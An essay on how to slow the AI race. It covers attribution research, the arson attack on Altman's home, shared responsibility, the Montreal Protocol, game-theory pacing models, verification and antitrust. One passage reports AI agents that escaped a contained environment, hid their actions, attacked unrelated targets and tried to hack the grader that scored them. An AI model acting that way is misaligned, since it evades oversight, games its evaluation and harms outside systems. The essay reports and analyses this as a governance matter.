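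Blame can also push bad conduct somewhere less visible. In *Sticks and Stones* (2008), the political scientist Emilie Hafner-Burton studied how governments in 145 countries behaved from 1975 to 2000 after activists, journalists and the United Nations publicly condemned them for human rights abuses. Some governments improved political rights, for example by holding elections, but continued or even increased killings and torture. Governments that attract condemnation are often already getting worse, so cause and effect are hard to separate. Still, AI developers could respond similarly, by publishing better policies while skipping tests that outsiders can't see.

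### How people decide whom to blame

Blame can change conduct only if the people who assign it notice conduct. Psychologists have found that observers often overlook a person's circumstances and focus on his character. In *The Attribution of Attitudes*, Jones and Harris (1967) had students read an essay for or against Fidel Castro and judge what its writer really thought. Some students learned that the writer had chosen his side, and others that an instructor had assigned it.

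Students rated each writer's support for Castro on a scale from 10 to 70. When writers had chosen their side, the ratings averaged about 60 for favorable essays and 17 for hostile ones. When the side was assigned, the averages were 44 and 23. Knowing about the assignment only halved the gap, from 42 points to 21, although an assigned essay should reveal little or nothing about its writer's beliefs.

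This result held up when psychologists repeated a later version of the experiment with about 7,200 people, using essays on capital punishment. Participants knew that the writers had been assigned their positions, yet on a 15-point scale they rated the writers' support for the death penalty at 11.0 when the essay argued for it and 4.5 when it argued against it. The gap was larger among people who found the essay more persuasive, so some of it may be reasonable. A person who argues a case well is perhaps a little more likely to believe it.

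Bertram Malle combined 173 studies in 2006 and found almost no difference, on average, in how much people attribute their own behavior and other people's to circumstances rather than character. Textbooks had long taught that people favor circumstances when explaining their own behavior and character when explaining other people's. That pattern did appear for bad events, but it reversed for good ones. Blame concerns bad events, so an executive may well see pressure where his critics see greed, but this looks more like self-protection than a general tendency to overlook circumstances.

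The tendency to explain events by people's character also varies. *Ability or luck*, a review of research on how people explain each other's success, reports that people make this error less often if they are reflective, feel accountable, or live in a collectivist society, and more often if they are stressed or exhausted.

The public may still be right about AI executives. Altman and Amodei chose to run AI companies, so they resemble the writers who chose their side. The experiments give more reason for caution in judging a company's spokesman, or a junior official defending a policy he inherited.

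#### The devil shift

Political conflict can also produce a "devil shift", in which opponents see each other as more powerful and more malicious than they are. Paul Sabatier and colleagues introduced the idea in a 1987 study of American land-use policy. Nilsson, Sandström and Nohrstedt (2020) report in *Beliefs, social identity, and the view of opponents in Swedish carnivore management* that this study supported the claim about motives but only partly supported the claim about power. A later study of water policy in Indonesia supported both.

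Nilsson and his co-authors surveyed members of Swedish committees on managing wolves, bears and other predators, which include hunters, conservationists, farmers and politicians. In southern Sweden in 2013, each coalition was more likely than its opponents to name the other side's interest as one of the most powerful. All eight members of the conservation coalition named hunting, compared with 21% of the 34 members of the hunting coalition. Among the hunting coalition, 74% named conservation, compared with two of the eight conservationists.

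Four years of sitting on committees together made no detectable difference to these views. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes that AI companies and their critics will see each other more accurately once they meet, but the groups were small, and every region had a committee, so there was no region without one for comparison. Nilsson and colleagues also had no independent measure of power, so one side could have been right about the other, and they didn't ask about malice.

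American voters provide better evidence on malice. PsyPost's *People tend to exaggerate the immorality of their political opponents* describes studies in which Democrats guessed that more than 30% of Republicans approved of tax fraud, when fewer than 5% did. Republicans guessed about 25% for Democrats, when under 3% did. Participants who learned the true figures dehumanized their opponents less and were more willing to deal with them. The exaggeration has limits, though, since people in research described by the British Psychological Society rated their political opponents as more stupid than evil.

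Policy actors also seem to misjudge each other's influence more when their positions are further apart, according to earlier findings cited in *The Space Between*, Katz's survey of people involved in New York's dispute over fracking. If the same is true of AI, people who want a permanent ban will misjudge the companies' influence more than people who want outside audits will.

These habits weaken blame as an incentive. A critic who has decided that Anthropic's leaders are cynics can treat their opposition to a law as greed and their support for it as a plan to burden rivals. The critic will sometimes be right, but a company that expects the same verdict either way faces the flat penalty described above, so blame gives it no reason to choose one over the other. Critics who want to influence a developer need to say in advance what would change their minds, and then change them if the developer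 does it.

### Does naming a culprit increase support for action?

Campaigners often assume that the public needs a villain. The best real-world evidence for this comes from the "truth" advertisements, which from 2000 told American teenagers that cigarette companies were manipulating them. Matthew Farrelly and colleagues estimated in 2005 that the campaign accounted for about 22% of the fall in youth smoking from 25.3% in 1999 to 18.0% in 2002, or about 1.6 percentage points. They compared places where teenagers had seen more of the advertisements with places where they had seen fewer, which is reasonable evidence that the campaign worked. It is weaker evidence that the campaign worked because it blamed the companies, since the advertisements were also unusually well made.

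A teenager could act alone on that message by not smoking. Slowing AI takes laws or agreements, so the more relevant question is whether blaming a culprit makes people support them. Michael Jones tested stories about climate change on Americans in 2014, varying the heroes and villains. The heroes influenced readers more than the villains.

A focus on individuals may draw attention away from policy. For *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991), the political scientist Shanto Iyengar showed people television news reports about problems such as poverty. Viewers of a report about one poor person tended to hold individuals responsible, while viewers of a report about general conditions were more likely to hold society or the government responsible. The people in these reports were mostly victims of the problem rather than its cause, so a story about a reckless chief executive might affect viewers differently.

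Anger probably helps most when people can see a way to act on it. In 2008, Martijn van Zomeren and colleagues combined the research on protest and other collective action and found that taking part was correlated with both a sense of injustice and a belief that the group could succeed, at roughly 0.35 each. These correlations can't show which came first, since joining a protest may make people angrier and more hopeful.

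None of these studies tested messages about AI. They give some reason to expect that blaming a company will get attention, but little to expect that blame without a remedy will lead to a law.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Blaming a person also carries a danger that payoff tables leave out. Early on April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco and set fire to a gate. No one was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old Texan at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly struck the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down and kill the people inside.

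The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (2026), in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, alleges that the defendant traveled to San Francisco to kill Altman. It also alleges that he was carrying a document that called for killing the chief executives of AI companies and their investors and listed names and addresses. He also faces eight state charges, including two of attempted murder. He pleaded not guilty in May.

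Both sides accept that he was worried about AI. Court filings cite his writings about "impending extinction", and his lawyer told reporters that he had publicly supported peaceful measures against the danger, according to Newsday (2026). The two sides disagree about what turned the worry into violence. Prosecutors describe weeks of planning, while the defense attributes his actions to a mental health crisis and denies that he wanted to harm anyone. The judge who kept him in custody accepted that he may be "seriously mentally ill" but put public safety first, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*.

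At a July hearing, his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis, and the judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19 (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). No court had yet decided what he intended or how far illness explained the attack. The New Yorker had published a critical investigation of Altman the week of the attack, but the timing doesn't show that the article influenced him.

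Altman responded with a photograph of his family and a post that called fear of AI justified and asked people to make the debate less heated. Zalmanson, in *The Double Language of the AI Race*, calls the response deeply understandable but finds it strange, because AI leaders had themselves spent years making the debate more heated. He argues that the companies present the technology as dangerous and then conclude that it must stay in the right hands, by which they mean their own.

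Zalmanson's complaint is strongest against companies that warn of disaster while resisting oversight. It is weaker against Altman's request for calm, because a person can consistently say that a technology is dangerous and that nobody should firebomb the people who make it. If warnings about AI are true, the public needs to hear them from both executives and critics.

The attack would have been a grave crime whatever it achieved, and it could have achieved very little. Killing a chief executive does not remove his company's investors, chips or rivals. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, it named an interim replacement the same day. Violence also gives companies a good reason to hide who works on what, and their lobbyists an easy way to dismiss peaceful critics. Those critics can reduce the risk by directing their anger at reversible decisions instead of treating a person's existence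 as the problem.

### Many hands

Suppose a developer releases a model before finishing its safety tests. Even a careful critic may struggle to say whose decision it was, because everyone involved can point to somebody else. Researchers trained the model, and the testing team accepted a shorter schedule. A manager chose the date because a rival had announced a launch. The chief executive approved it, investors had rewarded speed, and legislators had rejected a bill that would have required the tests.

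The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the *problem of many hands* in a 1980 article about government officials. So many people contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for it. People often blame whoever is at the top, but that person may not have known about the shortened tests. People also often blame the whole organization, which lets each person in it avoid individual responsibility.

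Thompson preferred to judge people one at a time, by what each contributed, what each knew and whether each was free to do otherwise. He didn't think "someone else would have done it" cancelled a person's responsibility. Responsibility also doesn't come in a fixed amount, so blaming the chief executive for the release date doesn't reduce the blame on the tester who signed a report she knew was incomplete.

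This method suits a single bad decision. It works less well for a race, because each decision that contributes to the race may look ordinary and defensible. For example, a developer buys more chips because its rival did, a researcher takes a better-paid job, and a pension fund buys shares in both companies.

#### Young's shared duty

The philosopher Iris Marion Young wrote about harms of this kind in *Responsibility for Justice*, published in 2011, after her death. Her main example is Sandy, a single mother whose building is about to be sold. She needs an affordable flat near her job and can't find one. When she settles for a smaller place, the landlord wants three months' rent in advance, which she doesn't have. She and her children may become homeless, although the landlords and agents she met all obeyed the law and some were kind to her.

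Young argued that blame is poorly suited to structural injustice because it picks out a few guilty people and so implies that everyone else is innocent. It also makes the accused defensive, when solving the problem requires their help. In her view, everyone whose actions help to sustain an unjust structure shares a responsibility to change it, even if they did nothing wrong. This responsibility is forward-looking, and people can fulfill it only by acting together. She reserved blame for cases where someone can show that a particular person did a particular wrong.

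Young suggested judging how heavy a person's duty is by how much power they have over the structure, how much they benefit from it, how much they stand to gain from changing it, and whether they belong to a group that can act. By these measures, the chief executive of a frontier developer has a great deal to do, and someone who uses a chatbot for recipes has very little. Employees rank high on the last measure because they already share an employer and are hard to replace. The 1,171 who signed *Pacing the Frontier* were doing roughly what Young asks, though signing is easier than most other ways of acting together.

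AI fits Young's theory less neatly than housing does. Thousands of landlords set the rents in Sandy's city, and no single landlord could have changed the market enough to help her much. Only a handful of companies lead the AI race, and some of their founders entered it knowing it would be dangerous. Ordinary blame applies more easily to AI because a few identifiable people made choices they could have made differently.

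#### Nussbaum's objection

Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the foreword to Young's book, thought this approach let people off too easily. Suppose a person has a duty to help change an unjust structure and does nothing for a year. Young would say she still has the duty. Nussbaum replied that the person also deserves blame for the year she did nothing, because otherwise she could neglect the duty forever without ever being at fault.

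Nussbaum's correction is persuasive, and it makes Young's duty more useful. Young was right that a person can help sustain a harmful race without having done anything blameworthy. But once people know about the harm and have a reasonable chance to reduce it, they can be judged on what they do with that chance. For AI developers, the Massachusetts proposal for independent reviews is one such chance. Any blame is then for something they chose, which it must be to work as a penalty.

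## Commitments, inspection and rules that could slow the race

Independent reviews would give outsiders more information about AI developers, but information alone doesn't slow developers down. A remedy that does has to reduce what they gain by racing, make each more confident that the others will hold back, or let each see whether the others do. Confidence is enough in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma somebody has to change the payoffs. Seeing a rival's progress helps in both games, as long as a developer that spots cheating can respond before the cheater has won.

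### How the Montreal Protocol changed the payoffs

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in refrigerators and spray cans, and these chemicals were destroying the ozone layer. Each country had a reason to free ride on other countries' cuts. The countries that joined the 1987 Montreal Protocol agreed to cut their own use. They also agreed to restrict trade in CFCs, and in some products containing them, with countries that stayed out.

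Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country saves $100 million a year by staying out of the treaty but loses $5 million a year in trade for every member. Staying out gains it a net $50 million a year when 10 countries have joined, but costs it $50 million when 30 have. Once membership passes 20, the remaining countries have a reason to join even if they don't care about ozone. The trade rule turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, where the problem is getting enough countries to join at the start. The treaty took effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's CFC consumption, had ratified it. In 1990 its members set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for substitutes. Every member of the United Nations has since joined.

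AI is a harder case, partly because chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, and nobody expected to dominate the world by making more CFCs. Scientists can also detect cheating on the treaty by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and a year later they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. Scientists have no comparable way to detect an AI training run from a distance.

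The closest equivalent to the CFC trade is the trade in advanced chips. The United States already restricts chip sales to China, and Amodei wants it to keep doing so while seeking an agreement on safety. These restrictions may slow China down, but if they apply whatever China does, they give it no reason to slow down voluntarily. A rule modeled on the Montreal Protocol would allow chip sales to countries that accept limits and inspection, and ban sales to countries that refuse. The United States would lose part of its advantage under such a rule, and access to the chips will be worth less to China as Chinese factories make better ones.

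### The July statement and the Hugging Face incident

The 1,171 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing down, which they said the world lacks. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind.

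John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that developers may need to coordinate. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that the others know it. Rivals in an assurance game often lack such knowledge. But signing is easy, so a signature is weak evidence of what a company would do when slowing down became expensive.

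The number of signatories later rose to 1,386. In a comment on the later version of *Pacing the Frontier*, Ilya Sutskever wrote that the plan "works only if it is done internationally" and that a bad implementation could make things worse.

The same month, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, the agents escaped a contained environment to cheat on their assigned tasks and concealed what they were doing. Amodei adds that they attacked targets unrelated to the task and tried to hack the "grader" that scored them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do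 hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

In the incident, a leading developer briefly lost control of its AI in a test, which gave developers a concrete reason to fear winning the race by skipping precautions. Amodei says less severe incidents have happened at other companies, including his own, and that every frontier developer should act as if this one had happened to it.

### Amodei's three steps

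The break-in was one of two reasons Amodei gave in September for wanting to slow down. The other was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments needn't take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this alone.
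2. **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

Amodei thinks calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behavior. He now believes an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

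He also ranked possible global agreements by difficulty, according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026). The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Next would come required tests before release, followed by a speed limit on AI that improves itself. The hardest would substantially limit the overall pace of development. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but let each country keep its deterrent.

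### How OpenAI, Musk and the White House responded

Within a day, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed with the call to slow down, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Altman said that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators, and that it didn't need to wait for a law or an exemption from competition law before addressing safety. He said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale of shares to the public. Musk responded favorably, but Altman named specific steps that a company could take at once. AI stocks fell that week, which suggests how investors might react to a company that slowed down a lot.

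The American government did not want a slowdown. On September 29, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) sums up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

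Audits could make developers more confident about each other's precautions, but they don't reduce the reward for getting ahead. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution has warned that outside auditing will remain "company-controlled" until the companies settle their commitments and publish them.

### Anthropic's November measures

On November 30 Amodei published a second essay, with five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The speed limit, the most specific of the five, would require a developer that has trained a much more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models.

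Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated how much time such measures would gain. The first three estimates below come from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, and the last from Larsen and Dean (2026), *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*.

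| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| **Six-week delay in one pretraining run** | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
| **14-day wait for every new model** | 2 weeks before AI fully automates AI research, 4 weeks before it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| **60-to-90-day wait for every new model** | 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months for the same milestones |
| **15% cap on the share of computing power for capabilities research** | About a year before a runaway acceleration in AI progress |

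The first three are medians with wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks the figure of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, got similar results for waiting periods, but they used the AI Futures Project's model, so their work checks the arithmetic and not the assumptions. They explain that a waiting period causes so little delay because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

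A delay in pretraining is easy to work around for a similar reason. Research continues, so the January run can use any better methods Anthropic finds in the meantime. Developers can also put more effort into reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting unseen data after pretraining. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

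Six weeks can therefore be a real sacrifice for Anthropic, which gets its next model later, while giving the world only a few extra days. The sacrifice may still be useful if it persuades rivals that Anthropic is willing to give something up. But a commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, which suggests that investors didn't expect the measures to cost much. One morning's trading is weak evidence, particularly for a company that had been public for less than two weeks.

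The delay also gives rivals little reason to join in, because as announced it doesn't depend on what they do.

### When two selfish firms would slow down

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government. In their model, each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). The safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, and a disaster becomes possible once the leading firm passes the threshold.

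Suppose a firm's profits grow by 20% a year when it races, its rival's racing reduces that growth by 10 percentage points, and the threshold rises at half the top speed. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow by 10% a year. If both keep to the speed of the threshold, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, profits grow by 5%. In the simplest version of the model, the risk is the same at any distance above the threshold. Both firms then do better by pacing if that risk is more than 5% a year, because racing together adds 5 percentage points to each firm's growth.

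A firm that slows down alone gives up more. Its own growth falls from 20% to 10%, and it still loses as much as before from its rival's racing. Even if the firm is ahead, so that slowing down removes the danger for a while, slowing down is worthwhile only if the risk is above 10% a year.

| Annual risk above the threshold | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| **Below 5%** | Both race |
| **Between 5% and 10%** | Both race or both pace |
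| **Above 10%** | Both pace, and constant racing is no longer an equilibrium |

In general, the two cutoffs are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, and between these values the firms are in an assurance game. Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs, to 2% and 4% if the threshold rises at 80% of the top speed. Funding safety research therefore has a second benefit in the model, because firms that care only about profit give up less of it by holding back.

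#### The leader and the follower

The pacing strategy lets a firm that is behind catch up. The follower races, and the leader may race too, but only up to a chosen distance above the threshold. The leader then pauses until either the threshold or the follower reaches it. Once the firms are level, they wait for the threshold to catch up if they are still above it, and then advance together at the threshold's speed.

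For example, suppose the leader is exactly at the threshold, with a lead worth six months of full-speed work. If the leader continues at half speed while the follower works at full speed, the follower catches up in a year. The follower's speed adds no danger because the follower is still below the threshold.

The leader gives up its lead to cooperate, and accepts this loss because a race might end its profits altogether. An agreement to pace is easier to reach early, because firms already far above the threshold would have to wait so long for safety to catch up that they race instead.

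#### What happens when progress is hidden

Developers use models internally before they release them, so a firm can speed up before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a fixed delay before a new capability becomes public, earns money and creates risk. A longer delay lets a cheating firm build a larger lead before its rival responds.

Suppose the firms in the example above also discount future profits by 15% a year. The formulas then imply that if the annual risk is above 10%, pacing can last however long the delay is. At 7.5%, it can survive a delay of about six years, and at 5.5%, only about one year. Below 5%, no amount of openness is enough to sustain it. Openness therefore matters most when the danger is barely large enough to make restraint worthwhile.

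Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the delay. They would have to tell rivals or the public how capable a company's unreleased models are, as well as whether the company follows its own safety rules. A company may resist revealing this. Disclosure also carries a risk, because in the *Racing to the Precipice* model, firms that learn they are almost level may cut more corners. But firms in that model can't respond to each other. If they can, knowing where a rival stands also lets them reward its restraint.

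The most optimistic assumption in Fudenberg and Koh's model is that both firms know where the threshold is, since cooperation collapsed in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment when players didn't know this. The model also has only two firms, so it doesn't cover a third that ignores the arrangement. On the other hand, it assumes the firms don't care what a disaster would do to anyone else, and pacing would be easier to sustain if they did.

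### Irving's pause that ends if nobody follows

A company that wants to slow down doesn't know whether its rivals would join it. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving proposes finding out by pausing first. A frontier developer would announce that it has stopped its large training runs, or all its capabilities research, and would move the staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. If others don't pause in response, it would resume training.

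The company can define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with its rivals. It then invites others to help improve it. The debate over SURA was mostly about whether a careful company should permanently give up its place in the race, and Irving's plan doesn't require that.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives an example of how much a failed attempt might reduce a firm's profits. A firm with a small lead slows to the speed of the threshold until its rival catches up. If the rival never slows down, the firm's expected profits are about 1.5% lower than if it had raced throughout. If the rival also slows down, they are about 7% higher by the same formulas. The attempt is therefore worthwhile if the leader thinks its rival is more than about 17% likely to join. The exact figure depends on the example, and a complete pause would reduce profits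 more than slowing down, but a leader doesn't have to be confident in its rival to try.

A company could instead promise to pause if others do. Irving doubts that this would be easier to get, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing and why, which companies don't usually do. His own plan has a milder form of the same problem, because somebody has to decide at the time of resuming whether a rival's two-week delay or partial halt counts as following. A company could reduce the ambiguity by announcing in advance when it will restart and what rivals must do to extend the pause.

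### Checking that developers comply

A complete stop is easier to check than a slower pace. If a developer says it has halted all large training runs, a single such run shows that it is lying, and many employees would know about the run. To check a developer's claim that it is advancing at a responsible speed, evaluators need some way to measure speed.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed common limits based partly on *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Lower perplexity usually means a more capable model. Developers would agree not to go below a certain level until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI. This would be a practical version of the threshold in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But Larsen, Lifland and Westover point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026) that a developer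 could game the number. For example, an extremely capable model built never to use the letter Z would have higher perplexity on ordinary text than its abilities suggest. They still think such limits would be useful alongside other measures.

Larsen and Dean propose measuring the computing power that goes into research instead. Developers would regularly disclose how they divide their computing power among different uses, and an independent auditor would check the figures. In their example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research, and a 15% cap would cut that share by about three-quarters. Counting chips is easier than judging a model's abilities, but a company could label capabilities research as safety research or as work for customers. The auditor would therefore need to see the work itself, as embedded evaluators would.

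A waiting period is also hard to check because outsiders can't see which model a company's engineers use. Evaluators working inside the company could, but no foreign evaluator currently has such access to a Chinese developer.

### Competition law

American competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, and this could rule out an agreement among AI developers to delay better models. Safety may not be a defense. In 1978, a society of professional engineers argued before the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court ruled that competitors can't justify restricting competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

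A company can still legally slow down on its own, and rivals can legally join in asking the government for a law. Anthropic's delay and Irving's pause are therefore legally safer than joint limits. A public offer to pause if others do is riskier, because regulators can treat an invitation to collude as unlawful even if nobody accepts it.

Amodei wants the government's help with these obstacles, but critics distrust the request. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the antitrust exemption a "ruse". In a response to Amodei that Huamani and Chan quote, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, similarly objects to "a small group of commercially aligned companies" writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

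The objection is strongest against an exemption that lets companies choose the limits themselves, since they could use it to protect their profits. It is weaker when the government sets the limit. If Congress required every developer to wait 60 days, the companies wouldn't need to agree on anything, and competition law wouldn't prevent the delay.

### China and open-weight models

None of these American measures binds Chinese developers. That limits the length of the joint pause in Plan C, which Alexander (2026) defends in *Against SURA*. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so if Chinese developers kept going at full speed, a pause of about that length would use up the lead.

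Whether this is long enough depends on how hard alignment is. Amodei thinks a year or two could make a great difference. Lifland and his colleagues think making the risk very small would take many years, longer than any American lead would last, so they think an agreement with China is probably necessary. They would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If China was determined to race anyway, they would resume as slowly as they could without losing. This is close to Irving's plan, but for a country instead of a company. It would also test Bessent's claim that the Chinese won't pause.

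The first official steps have been much smaller. In his November essay, Amodei welcomes White House moves to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. A hotline could stop one side from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI.

An essay from the Toda Peace Institute, *the limits of a coalition of democracies*, objects to leaving most countries out. It recommends a process in the UN General Assembly for verifying frontier AI, and an authority that could restrict the most dangerous systems and has legitimacy beyond any one coalition. China might accept such a body more easily than rules made in Washington. But it would take a long time to create, and Amodei is worried about the next 6 to 12 months.

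Open-weight models are a separate problem, whichever country they come from. Trade restrictions worked against CFCs partly because customs officers could stop a shipment, but a government can't recall a model's weights once a developer has published them. Checks by evaluators, waiting periods and limits on training therefore have to apply before publication. If they apply only to companies that keep their models private, slowing those companies down will mostly help open-weight developers catch up.

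### Do the leading companies gain?

Karpf and Gomez both worry that the companies already in front would write rules that suit them. Whether a rule favors the leaders depends partly on what it requires or limits. A requirement to host evaluators or pass expensive tests costs a small company a larger share of its budget, so it tends to protect the leaders. A ceiling on capabilities hurts the leader most, because the leader has to stop while others catch up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that paces itself eventually loses its whole lead. A cap on the share of computing power that companies can use for research still leaves the largest company doing the most research, but it also cuts that company's research the most.

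A ceiling can also save leading companies money. If they all stop spending billions to overtake each other, they may still keep their customers. American cigarette makers similarly saved a good deal of money they had been spending to compete with each other when television and radio advertising was banned in 1971. A rule that benefits the companies it restrains can still be worth having, but the savings are a reason to let newcomers in and to have someone other than the companies decide when the limit ends.

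Amodei answers part of the charge in his November proposals. He opposes a federal law that would stop most states from going further, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they obeyed every safety rule. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both. Liability reduces the gain from racing, since a company that cuts corners may have to pay for the damage. But Mowshowitz adds that liability isn't enough on its own. A company can't lose more than it owns, so once the possible damage exceeds its value, a larger disaster costs it nothing extra.
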